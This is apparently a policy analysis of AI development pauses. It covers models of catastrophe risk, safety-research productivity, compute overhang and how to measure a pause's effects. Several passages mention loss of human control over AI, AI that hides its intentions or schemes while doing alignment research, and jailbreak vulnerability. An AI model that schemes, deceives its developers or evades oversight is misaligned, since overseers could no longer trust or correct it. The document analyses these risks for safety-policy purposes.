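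Bostrom suspects that people's wishes for their families roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a safer, later launch for their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. To show that old people value staying alive, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study also suggests that old people are reluctant to give up the life they have for a better one, as an early launch would require.

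In the model, death is the worst possible outcome. If AI could leave some people permanently enslaved, the acceptable risk would be lower. In the extreme case where failure is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would fall from 97 per cent to 49 per cent.

### Cures without superintelligence, and superintelligence without cures

Medicine may also improve while developers wait, with or without help from existing models. Suppose ordinary progress doubled the average remaining life from 40 years to 80. Bostrom's threshold for never launching would fall only slightly, from 97 per cent to 94, but the break-even risk for waiting would fall by almost half, from 19 per cent to 10, because fewer people would die during each year of delay.

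Bostrom accepts this point and gives a stronger example. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now. He treats such a breakthrough as a special case, more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. That is reasonable if superintelligence is close and progress against ageing stays slow, but he gives no probability for either. His main results therefore don't include the chance that medicine greatly reduces age-related decline before superintelligence arrives.

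The reverse is possible too, since a safe superintelligence might fail to cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that mortality drops as soon as a launch succeeds, although he notes elsewhere that new treatments need long clinical trials and time to reach people around the world. Suppose a safe launch had only a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40. Its value would be

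0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years

and the threshold would fall from 97 per cent to 77. With a 1 per cent chance of a cure it would be 25. The break-even risk for waiting drops more slowly, from 19 per cent to 15 in the first case and 5 in the second. So a sceptic about cures should be much less willing to gamble than Bostrom, but someone who thinks a cure has even a one-in-ten chance should still regard each year of delay as costly.

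### If a pause never ends

These calculations all assume the delay ends on time. Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, but not necessarily for ever.

Some of the pauses Barnett cites as precedents were short, while others led to lasting bans. Scientists and officials soon lifted the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty ban in 1963, and many countries still prohibit human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every German nuclear plant. A government might also leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could do it. Barnett compares this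 with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

He gives two reasons why an AI pause might be extended by default. Governments might demand proof that new systems were safe, and nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. A compute overhang could also cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause was lifted, and that jump would look more frightening the longer the pause lasted.

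Bostrom adds that a government that has set a launch date may, for psychological reasons, postpone it each time it arrives, much as a swimmer who has decided to go in may still hesitate at the edge of cold water. Even leaders with consistent preferences could keep postponing if those in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single developer or international body controlled the timing.

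The risk that a pause becomes permanent therefore depends on who pauses. When one leading company or country stops, the pause tends to end as soon as a rival catches up. An enforced global ban removes that pressure, so although it best protects everyone's position in the race, it is also the kind of moratorium most likely to outlast its purpose.

Barnett's own argument gives some reason to think a pause is unlikely to be permanent. He believes that any country that broke a global ban could become immensely rich, and that enforcement would eventually require something close to a global police state, because training powerful AI keeps getting cheaper. One commenter on his essay argued that people and governments would almost certainly rather resume AI development than live under such a state. If so, a pause would probably not become permanent. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's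 people already live in closed autocracies, so a repressive regime isn't far-fetched. Even so, a global ban would need rival governments to cooperate for decades while each had a strong reason to cheat. The bans that have lasted covered technologies with much less money at stake, so they are weak evidence that a ban on AI would last.

A small chance of permanence could still change the result. In the earlier table, when a year's wait cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 45, it raises expected life from 700 years to 752. If the pause became permanent, people would have only their ordinary 40 years. A chance of permanence of about 7 per cent would cancel the gain:

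0.93 × 752 + 0.07 × 40 ≈ 702

This is below the bottom of Barnett's range, but his figure can't be used directly in the calculation. He estimates the total chance that society restricts AI for a long time, for any reason, and some of that chance exists with or without a short pause. A major accident, for example, might lead to a harsher ban if there had been no pause. The relevant number is how much a particular pause would raise the chance of a permanent one, which Barnett doesn't estimate.

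Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause also includes delays that would be optimal under Bostrom's model. If the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay for people now alive is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with discounting. An 11-year pause with no fixed end date would be close to the best choice in that case, but Barnett's definition would count it as indefinite.

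## How much safety would a pause buy?

Bostrom's best delay ranged from nothing to 14 years, depending partly on how fast he assumed safety work lowers the risk. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that no one has measured this speed in terms of hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe. He models what a pause would achieve if safety research were more or less productive.

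### State hazard and step hazard

The model follows one AI company whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 45 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 50 per cent for capability research (which produces stronger models) and 5 per cent for safety research. It starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and takes 18 months to build one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress speeds up because stronger models do faster research, and the company makes the second half of the progress in the last three months.

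The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger from each month of using an AI system of a given capability, since a system in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because people still use the existing systems.

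Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of a permanent catastrophe is about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly below 12 per cent because such a catastrophe can happen only once.

Slowing down doesn't automatically make AI safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs ten months to reach a certain capability, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.2. The total hazard, H, is 0.3, and the probability of catastrophe is 26 per cent. At half speed, the company takes the same steps but spends 20 months with dangerous models, so H rises to 0.4 and the probability to 33 per cent. The slowdown would reduce the risk only if safety researchers used the extra time to lower the hazards enough. If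 they halved both hazards throughout, H would fall to 0.2 and the probability to 18 per cent.

### A 57-fold reduction

Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise that hazard across the whole industry will not exceed about 0.05 a month, or roughly 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. The regulator also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

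Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to cause a catastrophe after 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling. Since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57, safety research must halve the hazard 5.8 times. In the scenario, a company that puts all its compute into safety research needs 2.9 months for each halving, so it needs

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

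Development may last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The safety research would take 17 months at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity it would take 34 months, and no schedule could keep both promises. Both can be kept only if productivity is at least 57 per cent of the assumed value (the match with the 57-fold reduction is a coincidence).

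That minimum is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the stronger models. Gan therefore tests a policy that a company could follow. For a year, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops stronger models at the original pace, 12 months late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

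This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent at that productivity and 2 per cent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 per cent if AI development continues at full speed. Between 57 and 69 per cent of the assumed productivity, he can't tell whether any policy would work.

The policy would lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years. This figure understates the harm to customers, who would get nothing for 30 months, because services in the model grow so quickly that the first two years provide only about 7 per cent of the five-year total. Most proposed moratoriums are much milder because they would leave existing models in use. A gentler version of the policy does only safety research for seven and a half months and then reserves 39 per cent of compute for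 customers. It would lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value and leave a risk of 8 per cent, but only if safety research is as productive as assumed.

The loss of services also depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the stricter policy would reduce services over five years by 43 per cent, because customers would get nothing for the first four years.

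### Early months and late months

A month's pause gives researchers time to learn things that make all later models safer, but it also means another month of exposure to the current one. Gan expresses the value of a month as

value = m × A − w

where m is the proportion by which a month of research lowers later hazard, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state hazard of the current model. At the company's usual level of safety research, m is about 0.086. His equations give these values:

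| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | State hazard per month (w) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 1.39 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| Month 15 | 1.04 | 0.053 | +0.036 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause at the beginning lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 72, or to 68 if the company also moves its capability research compute into safety research for that month. The value of pausing for a month turns negative at about month 15.9, because by then the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge has less hazard left to reduce. The turning point moves to month 16.7 if the compute goes to safety research, and to month 14.8 if all of it goes to customers.

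These results assume that research is equally productive throughout and that early discoveries still apply to later models. Bostrom expected researchers to learn most from a system that was nearly ready to launch, so he favoured a late pause. Gan tests a version of this idea with a 12-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start is month 9.2. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the beginning. If only one of these conditions is true, starting at or near the beginning is still best.

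In this scenario, pausing too early does little harm, while pausing too late can be worse than not pausing. This favours an early pause, since nobody would know when month 15.9 had arrived. The result depends on the early models having a very low state hazard. If models already in use were more dangerous, each month of the pause would add more risk.

### Compute overhang

Developers may keep buying chips during a pause, and chip designers may keep improving them. When the pause ends, developers can use this compute overhang to make up some of the lost time. In the model, catching up cancels more than half the delay. A company that pauses for 12 months at the beginning and then returns to its usual division of compute reaches the final AI model 5.2 months late. After a six-month pause, it is 2.4 months late.

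Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that rapid catch-up afterward would make AI more dangerous. Researchers make models safe by testing them and correcting the faults they find before the next model arrives, and rapid catch-up would leave less time for this. A longer pause would make the problem worse. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause.

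The model gives the opposite result for an early pause. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company would later move through the dangerous levels faster. But Gan assumes that a rushed advance is no more dangerous than a slow one, which is hard to accept if developers need time to test each model. He acknowledges that catching up could add risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

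The company can use the same extra chips for safety research if a regulator prevents it from using them to catch up. In the 12-month policy described earlier, the company could quadruple its capability research when development resumes, but it keeps that research at its original level and gives the rest of its compute to safety. A moratorium that simply expired would not have this effect. A regulator would have to limit capability research after the pause and distinguish it from safety research, which can be difficult because safety work sometimes makes models more capable too.

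The size of the overhang is also uncertain. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. If investors bought fewer chips because of a pause, developers would catch up more slowly afterwards, but they would also have less spare compute for safety.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk at full speed and the 12 months a rival would need to catch up. The group also judged that the risk would fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

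Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that last judgement. He treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the beginning and calculates that, for the risk to fall from 75 to 40 per cent, a month of research at the company's usual level must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The model therefore can't provide independent evidence that a pause would reduce risk, because one of its inputs is a guess about how much a pause would reduce it.

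A different guess could reverse the main result. If the AI Futures Project had expected the regime to leave a 60 per cent risk instead of 40 per cent, the same equations would give a monthly reduction of 3.6 per cent. Even if the company used all its compute for safety research, it would then need more than 31 months to meet the same ceiling, rather than the 30 it has.

The choice of 75 per cent affects the size of a pause's benefit more than whether both promises can hold. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and that median estimates of the danger in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk would lower the ceiling in his method proportionally, so the company would still have to reduce the hazard by the same factor, but the benefit of a pause in percentage points would be much smaller.

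The low risks of 2 and 8 per cent also depend on his own assumptions, including how much extra compute helps. He assumes that safety research produces about half its usual knowledge without dedicated compute, for instance by studying models already in use, and that additional compute brings diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, giving safety research 20 times its usual share of compute makes it only 2.7 times as productive. That seems cautious, but it isn't based on any measurement.

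### More safety research without a pause

A company can also do more safety research without delaying capability research, by taking compute from its customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan applies the same scenario to this choice. Customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company does most of the extra safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, it falls to 14 per cent.

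Also slowing capability research improves on this by less than one percentage point if customers can lose no more than that amount of service. By the other paper's valuation, the loss is less than 1 per cent of five-year services, compared with 13 per cent for the 12-month policy, though the remaining risk is much higher. A pause should therefore not get credit for the whole fall in risk if the company could have achieved part of it by moving compute.

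Whether a company should take compute for safety from customers or from capability research depends on how it divides its compute now. Gan finds that cutting capability research is the cheaper option when it uses more than about 64 per cent of compute. One leading laboratory's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 per cent of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. He therefore concludes that the laboratory should take the compute from capability research, which would also slow its progress.

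### Does safety research need stronger models?

One argument against a pause is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. People making this argument in 2023 pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose language models and worked mainly on theory and small experiments. They thought this work achieved little. Useful methods, such as using people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, came once there were capable models to train. They expected a pause to stall progress again.

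The history supports part of this argument, since nobody could test a method for controlling a capable model before such a model existed. But comparing the years before and after 2020 doesn't isolate the effect of better models, because safety research also gained many more people and much more money. And researchers could still study the models of 2026 during a pause, which is very different from having no capable models to study.

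Amodei, who also saw little point in a pause in 2023, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers plausibly learn more from models that actually misbehave, but he doesn't estimate how much more. "Almost endless" is also doubtful, because during a long pause researchers might learn most of what they can from existing models and then progress more slowly. In Gan's model, the rate of progress never falls, however long the company waits.

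### Automated safety researchers

AI may also speed up safety research by doing some of the work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on that problem.

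Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment work, which has more promising ideas than people to try them. If they are right, giving safety teams more chips during a pause will achieve little unless AI agents can use the chips to do research. If agents can, the extra compute may help more than the model's 20-to-2.7 ratio implies.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test, in which agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to prompts that get round a model's safeguards. For each problem, the agents devised training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests without greatly reducing its general ability.

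The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in audits of the model's behaviour over longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers didn't improve the results. This is good evidence that agents can do useful safety work when they have a reliable way to score it.

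The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't show how much faster researchers will make AI safe. They say it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI, and they chose problems that public tests could already detect. Suppose AI agents halve how often a model deceives people in such a test. The chance of catastrophe might also halve, or it might barely change if the danger comes from a rarer kind of deception that the test never triggers.

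Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the audits are only a stand-in for misbehaviour in real use. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because developers rely heavily on such training to make models more capable. In Gan's scenario, an initial 12-month pause, with capability research compute moved to safety, leaves a risk of 15 per cent if the safety knowledge remains fully useful, and 31 per cent if half of it is lost as models become more capable. The success on larger models is mildly encouraging, but a larger model of the same generation may differ much less from the original than a future model would.

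*Can we safely automate alignment research* is optimistic about how much experimental work AI could do, including finding better ways to check other AI systems. It identifies two main obstacles. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and the AI doing the research may be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Either problem could leave developers with a lot of research but little extra protection, and they might not realize it.

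### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland wants many years. Lifland and his colleagues don't expect a year or two to be enough time to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research.

Disagreement about safety productivity would be enough to explain this. The table shows the risk left by pauses of different lengths, calculated with Gan's equations. Each pause starts at the beginning of the 18-month period, and the company moves its capability research compute into safety until the pause ends. The company then follows its original path without catching up. The risk without a pause is 75 per cent in every column.

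| Length of pause | Productivity as assumed | A quarter as productive | A tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 56% | 68% |
| 2 years | 3% | 39% | 61% |
| 5 years | 1% | 12% | 42% |
| 10 years | 1% | 5% | 23% |

If the first column is right, two years could make a great difference, as Amodei believes, but if the last is right, even ten years would be too short. We can't tell from the experiments with automated researchers which column is closest, because none of them measured a change in the chance of catastrophe. The table may also overstate the benefit of long pauses, since the calculation assumes that researchers never run out of things to learn from the same models.

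The risk in the first column stops falling at about 1 per cent because people are still using the existing model during the pause. More safety research eventually makes that model very safe, but it can't remove the risk in the first months, before researchers have learned much.

The table counts the delay in the arrival of dangerous models, which can be much shorter than the announced pause. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, meant partly to allow time to improve alignment, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. At the monthly rate of 8.3 per cent, three extra days of safety research would remove less than 1 per cent of later hazard and lower a 75 per cent risk by about 0.3 percentage points. The engineers Anthropic moved to safety work may contribute more than the delay, since they would increase the research done in every later month.

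## How could a pause be designed so that its effects can be measured?

The pauses of 2026 were hard to evaluate partly because the companies chose their own dates and kept most of the relevant records. Anyone planning a moratorium could address some of these problems beforehand while barely reducing safety. Other designs would make the moratorium's effects measurable only by letting some developers continue the work it targets.

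### Recording a baseline

An evaluator needs a record of each developer's progress that begins before anyone expects a pause. Public test scores can't provide all of it, because they leave out unreleased models and, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies for evidence of that speedup.

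Anthropic released one such set of figures in September 2026 and plans to update it regularly. They cover how much of its AI research Claude does, how the company monitors its AI agents, and how it divides compute between safety and other research. The main figure uses a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that 26 per cent of the company's AI research had reached this level by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

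凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, sorted into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges that it is risky to have AI grade AI and that laboratories have no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If Anthropic replaced the grading model partway through a pause, the index could also move even though the work hadn't changed. To prevent this, the company would need to keep the old grader or have the new one rate the old tasks again.

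A baseline also needs many measurements. The 26 per cent figure will reach about 51 per cent by February 2027 if it keeps rising in a straight line, or about 92 per cent if it follows the S-shaped curve that is common when a technology spreads. If a pause kept it at 26 per cent, an evaluator would conclude that the pause had prevented a rise of either 25 or 66 percentage points, depending on the choice of curve. The company's figure for safety research, about 6 per cent of the compute it uses for AI research, comes from a single week in July, so outsiders can't tell how much it normally varies.

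### Forecasts made in advance

Before a pause begins, forecasters could publish two predictions of progress, one with the pause and one without. If the pause goes ahead, nobody can check the second prediction. But forecasters could test their methods on earlier periods when nobody paused, by comparing their predictions with what happened. Their usual error would show how large the pause's effect would have to be for them to detect it.

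Suppose six-month predictions of the best score on Epoch's index typically miss by 2 points. At the recent pace of progress, a complete six-month halt would leave the score about 7.5 points lower than predicted, a clearly detectable difference. A one-month halt would lower it by only about 1.25 points, which is within the usual prediction error.

Forecasters should also state in advance which measures they will use and how they will analyse them. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so an analyst who chose the method afterwards could make the same pause appear to have a large or a small effect. Relying on one measure is also risky. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single strong result may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that a company can't sustain. He also looks at revenue, researchers'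 productivity and the price of compute.

Of these design choices, only publishing a start date would make a pause less safe, because it gives developers time to rush their work before the pause begins. Evaluators could reduce the rush's effect on their results by using measurements that companies already publish every month or quarter, which would let them end the baseline period before the announcement.

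### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that reports on its own pause may want to exaggerate the cost, to show how much it has sacrificed, or play it down for investors. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how even a well-meant internal measurement can be biased toward one answer. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research, mainly on the basis of a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning anything below 50 per cent, and the survey's wording referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted the five people whose first answers had suggested a higher chance, and one of them never directly answered the question.

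METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It recommended larger surveys with neutral wording, and regular tracking of research spending and algorithmic efficiency (the compute needed to reach a given performance). Both would be useful baselines for a pause.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and can no longer veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

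Evaluators with this kind of access could record when a training run stopped and restarted, how the freed chips were used in the meantime, and how unreleased models scored. Outsiders couldn't check any of this for Anthropic's winter postponement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information, which an evaluation of a pause would need most, among the facts the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. METR might be able to confirm that a pause happened but not be allowed to publish the data needed to measure its effects.

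An evaluation of a general pause would also need similar access at every developer. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He was more pleased that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it usually falls as pretraining improves. It could show a slowdown in pretraining that closely bunched test scores would not, though it is a poor measure of what a finished model can do.

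The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could assign evaluators instead.

### Starting on different dates

Developers could start their pauses at different times, so that those still working serve as a comparison group, which would be missing if everyone paused at once. Suppose that developers A, B and C each gain 1.25 points a month on a capability index while working, and that each must pause for six months. A pauses immediately, B after two months and C after four. The table shows how many points each has gained.

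| Month | A | B | C | Each developer, if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After four months, comparing A with C gives an estimated loss of 5 points, which is correct if C hasn't reacted to A's pause. All three finish at the same level, and any model more than 5 points above the starting level arrives six months late, as it would if all three had paused at the same time. But the first 5 points of progress arrive on the usual date. If models become dangerous 3 points above today's level, staggering the pause removes the whole delay it was meant to provide.

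Shorter gaps between the start dates reduce the danger and the information by the same amount, because each point C gains over A is both evidence of the pause's effect and capability that the pause has not delayed. C might also refuse to pause when its turn came, because by month 4 it would have the best model in the world.

A lottery should set the order, since companies would otherwise pick convenient dates. It would also let evaluators calculate how likely the results would be by chance. Three developers can start in only six different orders, so even a perfect match between starting order and progress would occur by chance one time in six. With five developers, the figure is one in 120, or 0.8 per cent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would require at least six developers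 with six different dates.

The guidelines also advise researchers to randomise whole groups when their members affect one another. For frontier developers, the right group may be the entire industry, which would leave no other group for comparison. Staggered starts are therefore most defensible for a mild restriction, such as a waiting period before developers can use a new model for research, at a time when few people think the next few points of progress are dangerous.

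### Drawing lots for safety research

Researchers could estimate safety productivity even if the pause covered every developer. Companies in a pause would have spare chips and engineers. They could fund the most promising safety projects in full, reject the weakest, and draw lots to decide which of the rest get ten times their usual compute. Outside testers who didn't know which projects had received the extra compute would then score the results on tests that the project teams had never seen.

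Such a trial would need about 63 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, or about 107 at the stricter 0.5 per cent threshold. A single company may not have that many projects, but several companies together might. AI agents that run their own safety experiments could also make the numbers easier to reach.

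Companies could also randomise how they reassign staff. If Anthropic had drawn lots to decide which of its safety and security teams received reassigned engineers first, it could have compared those teams with the ones still waiting. It would have had to treat teams that work closely together as one unit in the draw, because a discovery in one would soon help the others.

The lottery sacrifices little safety, since it only decides between projects or teams that look about equally deserving. The results could replace some of the guesses behind Gan's model, such as the effect of extra compute on safety research. They would not show how much the chance of catastrophe falls when test results improve. Companies could also run these trials before any pause, when the findings would be more useful because they could help governments decide whether to have one.

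### When should a pause end?

The rule for ending a pause determines how much anyone can learn from it.

| Rule | What allows development to continue | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The date arrives | Whether training has stopped |
| Danger test | Models pass safety tests | Models' abilities and safeguards |
| Monthly risk cap | Assessed risk stays below the cap | The risk itself, as assessors judge it |
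| Adaptive speed limit | New evidence raises the permitted level | Models' capability and evidence of harm |

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to evaluate, because the length of the pause doesn't depend on how well the safety work goes. It is also the rule most likely to end a pause while the danger remains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Forecasters would then have to predict the length of the pause before they could predict its effects.

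Tests for dangerous capabilities can determine when a pause starts as well as when it ends. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer stop training and releasing a model, and similar models, whenever the model failed a set of these tests. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause similar work. Everyone would resume only after an investigation, new precautions, and perhaps harder tests than the ones that triggered the pause. Alaga and Schuett considered running this scheme through voluntary pauses, a contract between companies, a single auditor for all of them, or a legal requirement. They found the single auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and seemed realistic to arrange.

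Supporters of conditional pauses, which would begin only if tests showed that a model was dangerous, argue that researchers would have stronger models to study and that more people would accept a rule against building something demonstrably dangerous. An unconditional pause is simpler and harder to game. Which is better depends largely on whether the tests would detect the danger in time. Some tests are themselves risky, because testers have to try to bring out the dangerous behaviour.

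Coordinated pausing prevents researchers from comparing a model that barely fails a test with a similar one that barely passes, because it stops developers with similar models too. Developers might also adjust their tests or models to finish just below the limit. Alaga and Schuett add that a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a similar if-then rule with a milder consequence. Once automated AI research passed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from risky work to new applications or safety. Evaluators could measure how much compute moved, but they would also need to know how the companies would have used it otherwise.

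The AI Futures Project's monthly cap on risk would rely on outside assessors. Its example is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Over a year, that adds up to about 11 per cent for one company and about 30 per cent for three companies with independent risks. A year without a catastrophe would not confirm the assessors' estimates. If they put a company's monthly risk at 1 per cent and it was really 3 per cent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would still be 69 per cent.

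Minimum shares of compute are easier to monitor. Gan describes an example from the AI Futures Project that reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Safety would receive five-sixths of all research compute, compared with about 6 per cent in Anthropic's sample week. But a gap that large would give companies a strong incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety work, so the recorded rise in safety research would be a poor measure of the actual rise.

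In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which rule works best when a firm may know more than its regulator and may care too little about harm to others. In their model, the firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or harmful, and it can't reverse an increase. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting. The regulator works out the path it would choose itself, given what it knows, and makes that path the highest level the firm may reach at each date. The limit adapts to new evidence, and a pause is a period in which it doesn't rise.

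The rule always lets the firm go more slowly. A firm that does so probably has private evidence that waiting is worthwhile, and if that evidence worries a reckless firm, it should worry everyone else too. For this reason, no other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. If governments behave like the regulator in the model, this would ease the fear that they will keep postponing the end of a pause.

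But under the speed limit, nobody can observe what faster progress would have brought, because all the firms that want to go faster will stop at the limit. The model also has only one firm and no foreign rival, and its regulator can see the level of the technology and enforce the limit perfectly.

### A pause built into the chips

Three professors at Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a "hardwired pause" that their research group proposed in 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models but could still make chips that only run approved models, for example by building a model's settings permanently into the circuits. As production of these chips grew, governments would phase out the older ones. The professors think this is enforceable because chipmaking depends on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it gets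 their mirrors from a single German firm. Anyone who secretly trained a much stronger model would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

The effects of a pause that restricted chip production would be difficult to measure because it would have no clear start or end date. It would take hold gradually as old chips left service, and it would end gradually because factories would need time to switch back. Developers would build up a much smaller compute overhang than in a pause that left chip production alone, and each month of the pause would probably delay progress more.

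The proposal allows "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. A preserve couldn't serve as a full comparison group. It would have to train frontier models to show how fast they would have improved without the pause, and that training would create the danger the pause was meant to prevent.

A research preserve could still measure part of the progress lost during a pause. Its researchers could train small models every few months and record how much compute they needed to reach a fixed score. This would track improvements in algorithms, but not the progress that larger computers would have brought, and methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. The same record would help with enforcement, because inspectors could use it to estimate how many chips a secret project would need.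 If a project needs 400,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number each year, it will need only 100,000 in two years. Publishing the algorithms would speed up that decline, so a preserve might have to publish its measurements but keep its methods secret, which would make it less transparent than its designers intend.

Preserves would also be good places for randomised trials of safety research, because inspectors would already be recording how everyone used the chips. The professors warn that countries need a thorough count of existing chips before the pause begins. They also warn that the makers of approved models could become protected monopolists. If so, high prices would add to the pause's cost for users, and an evaluator who looked only at delayed technology would miss that cost.

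### A first pause as practice

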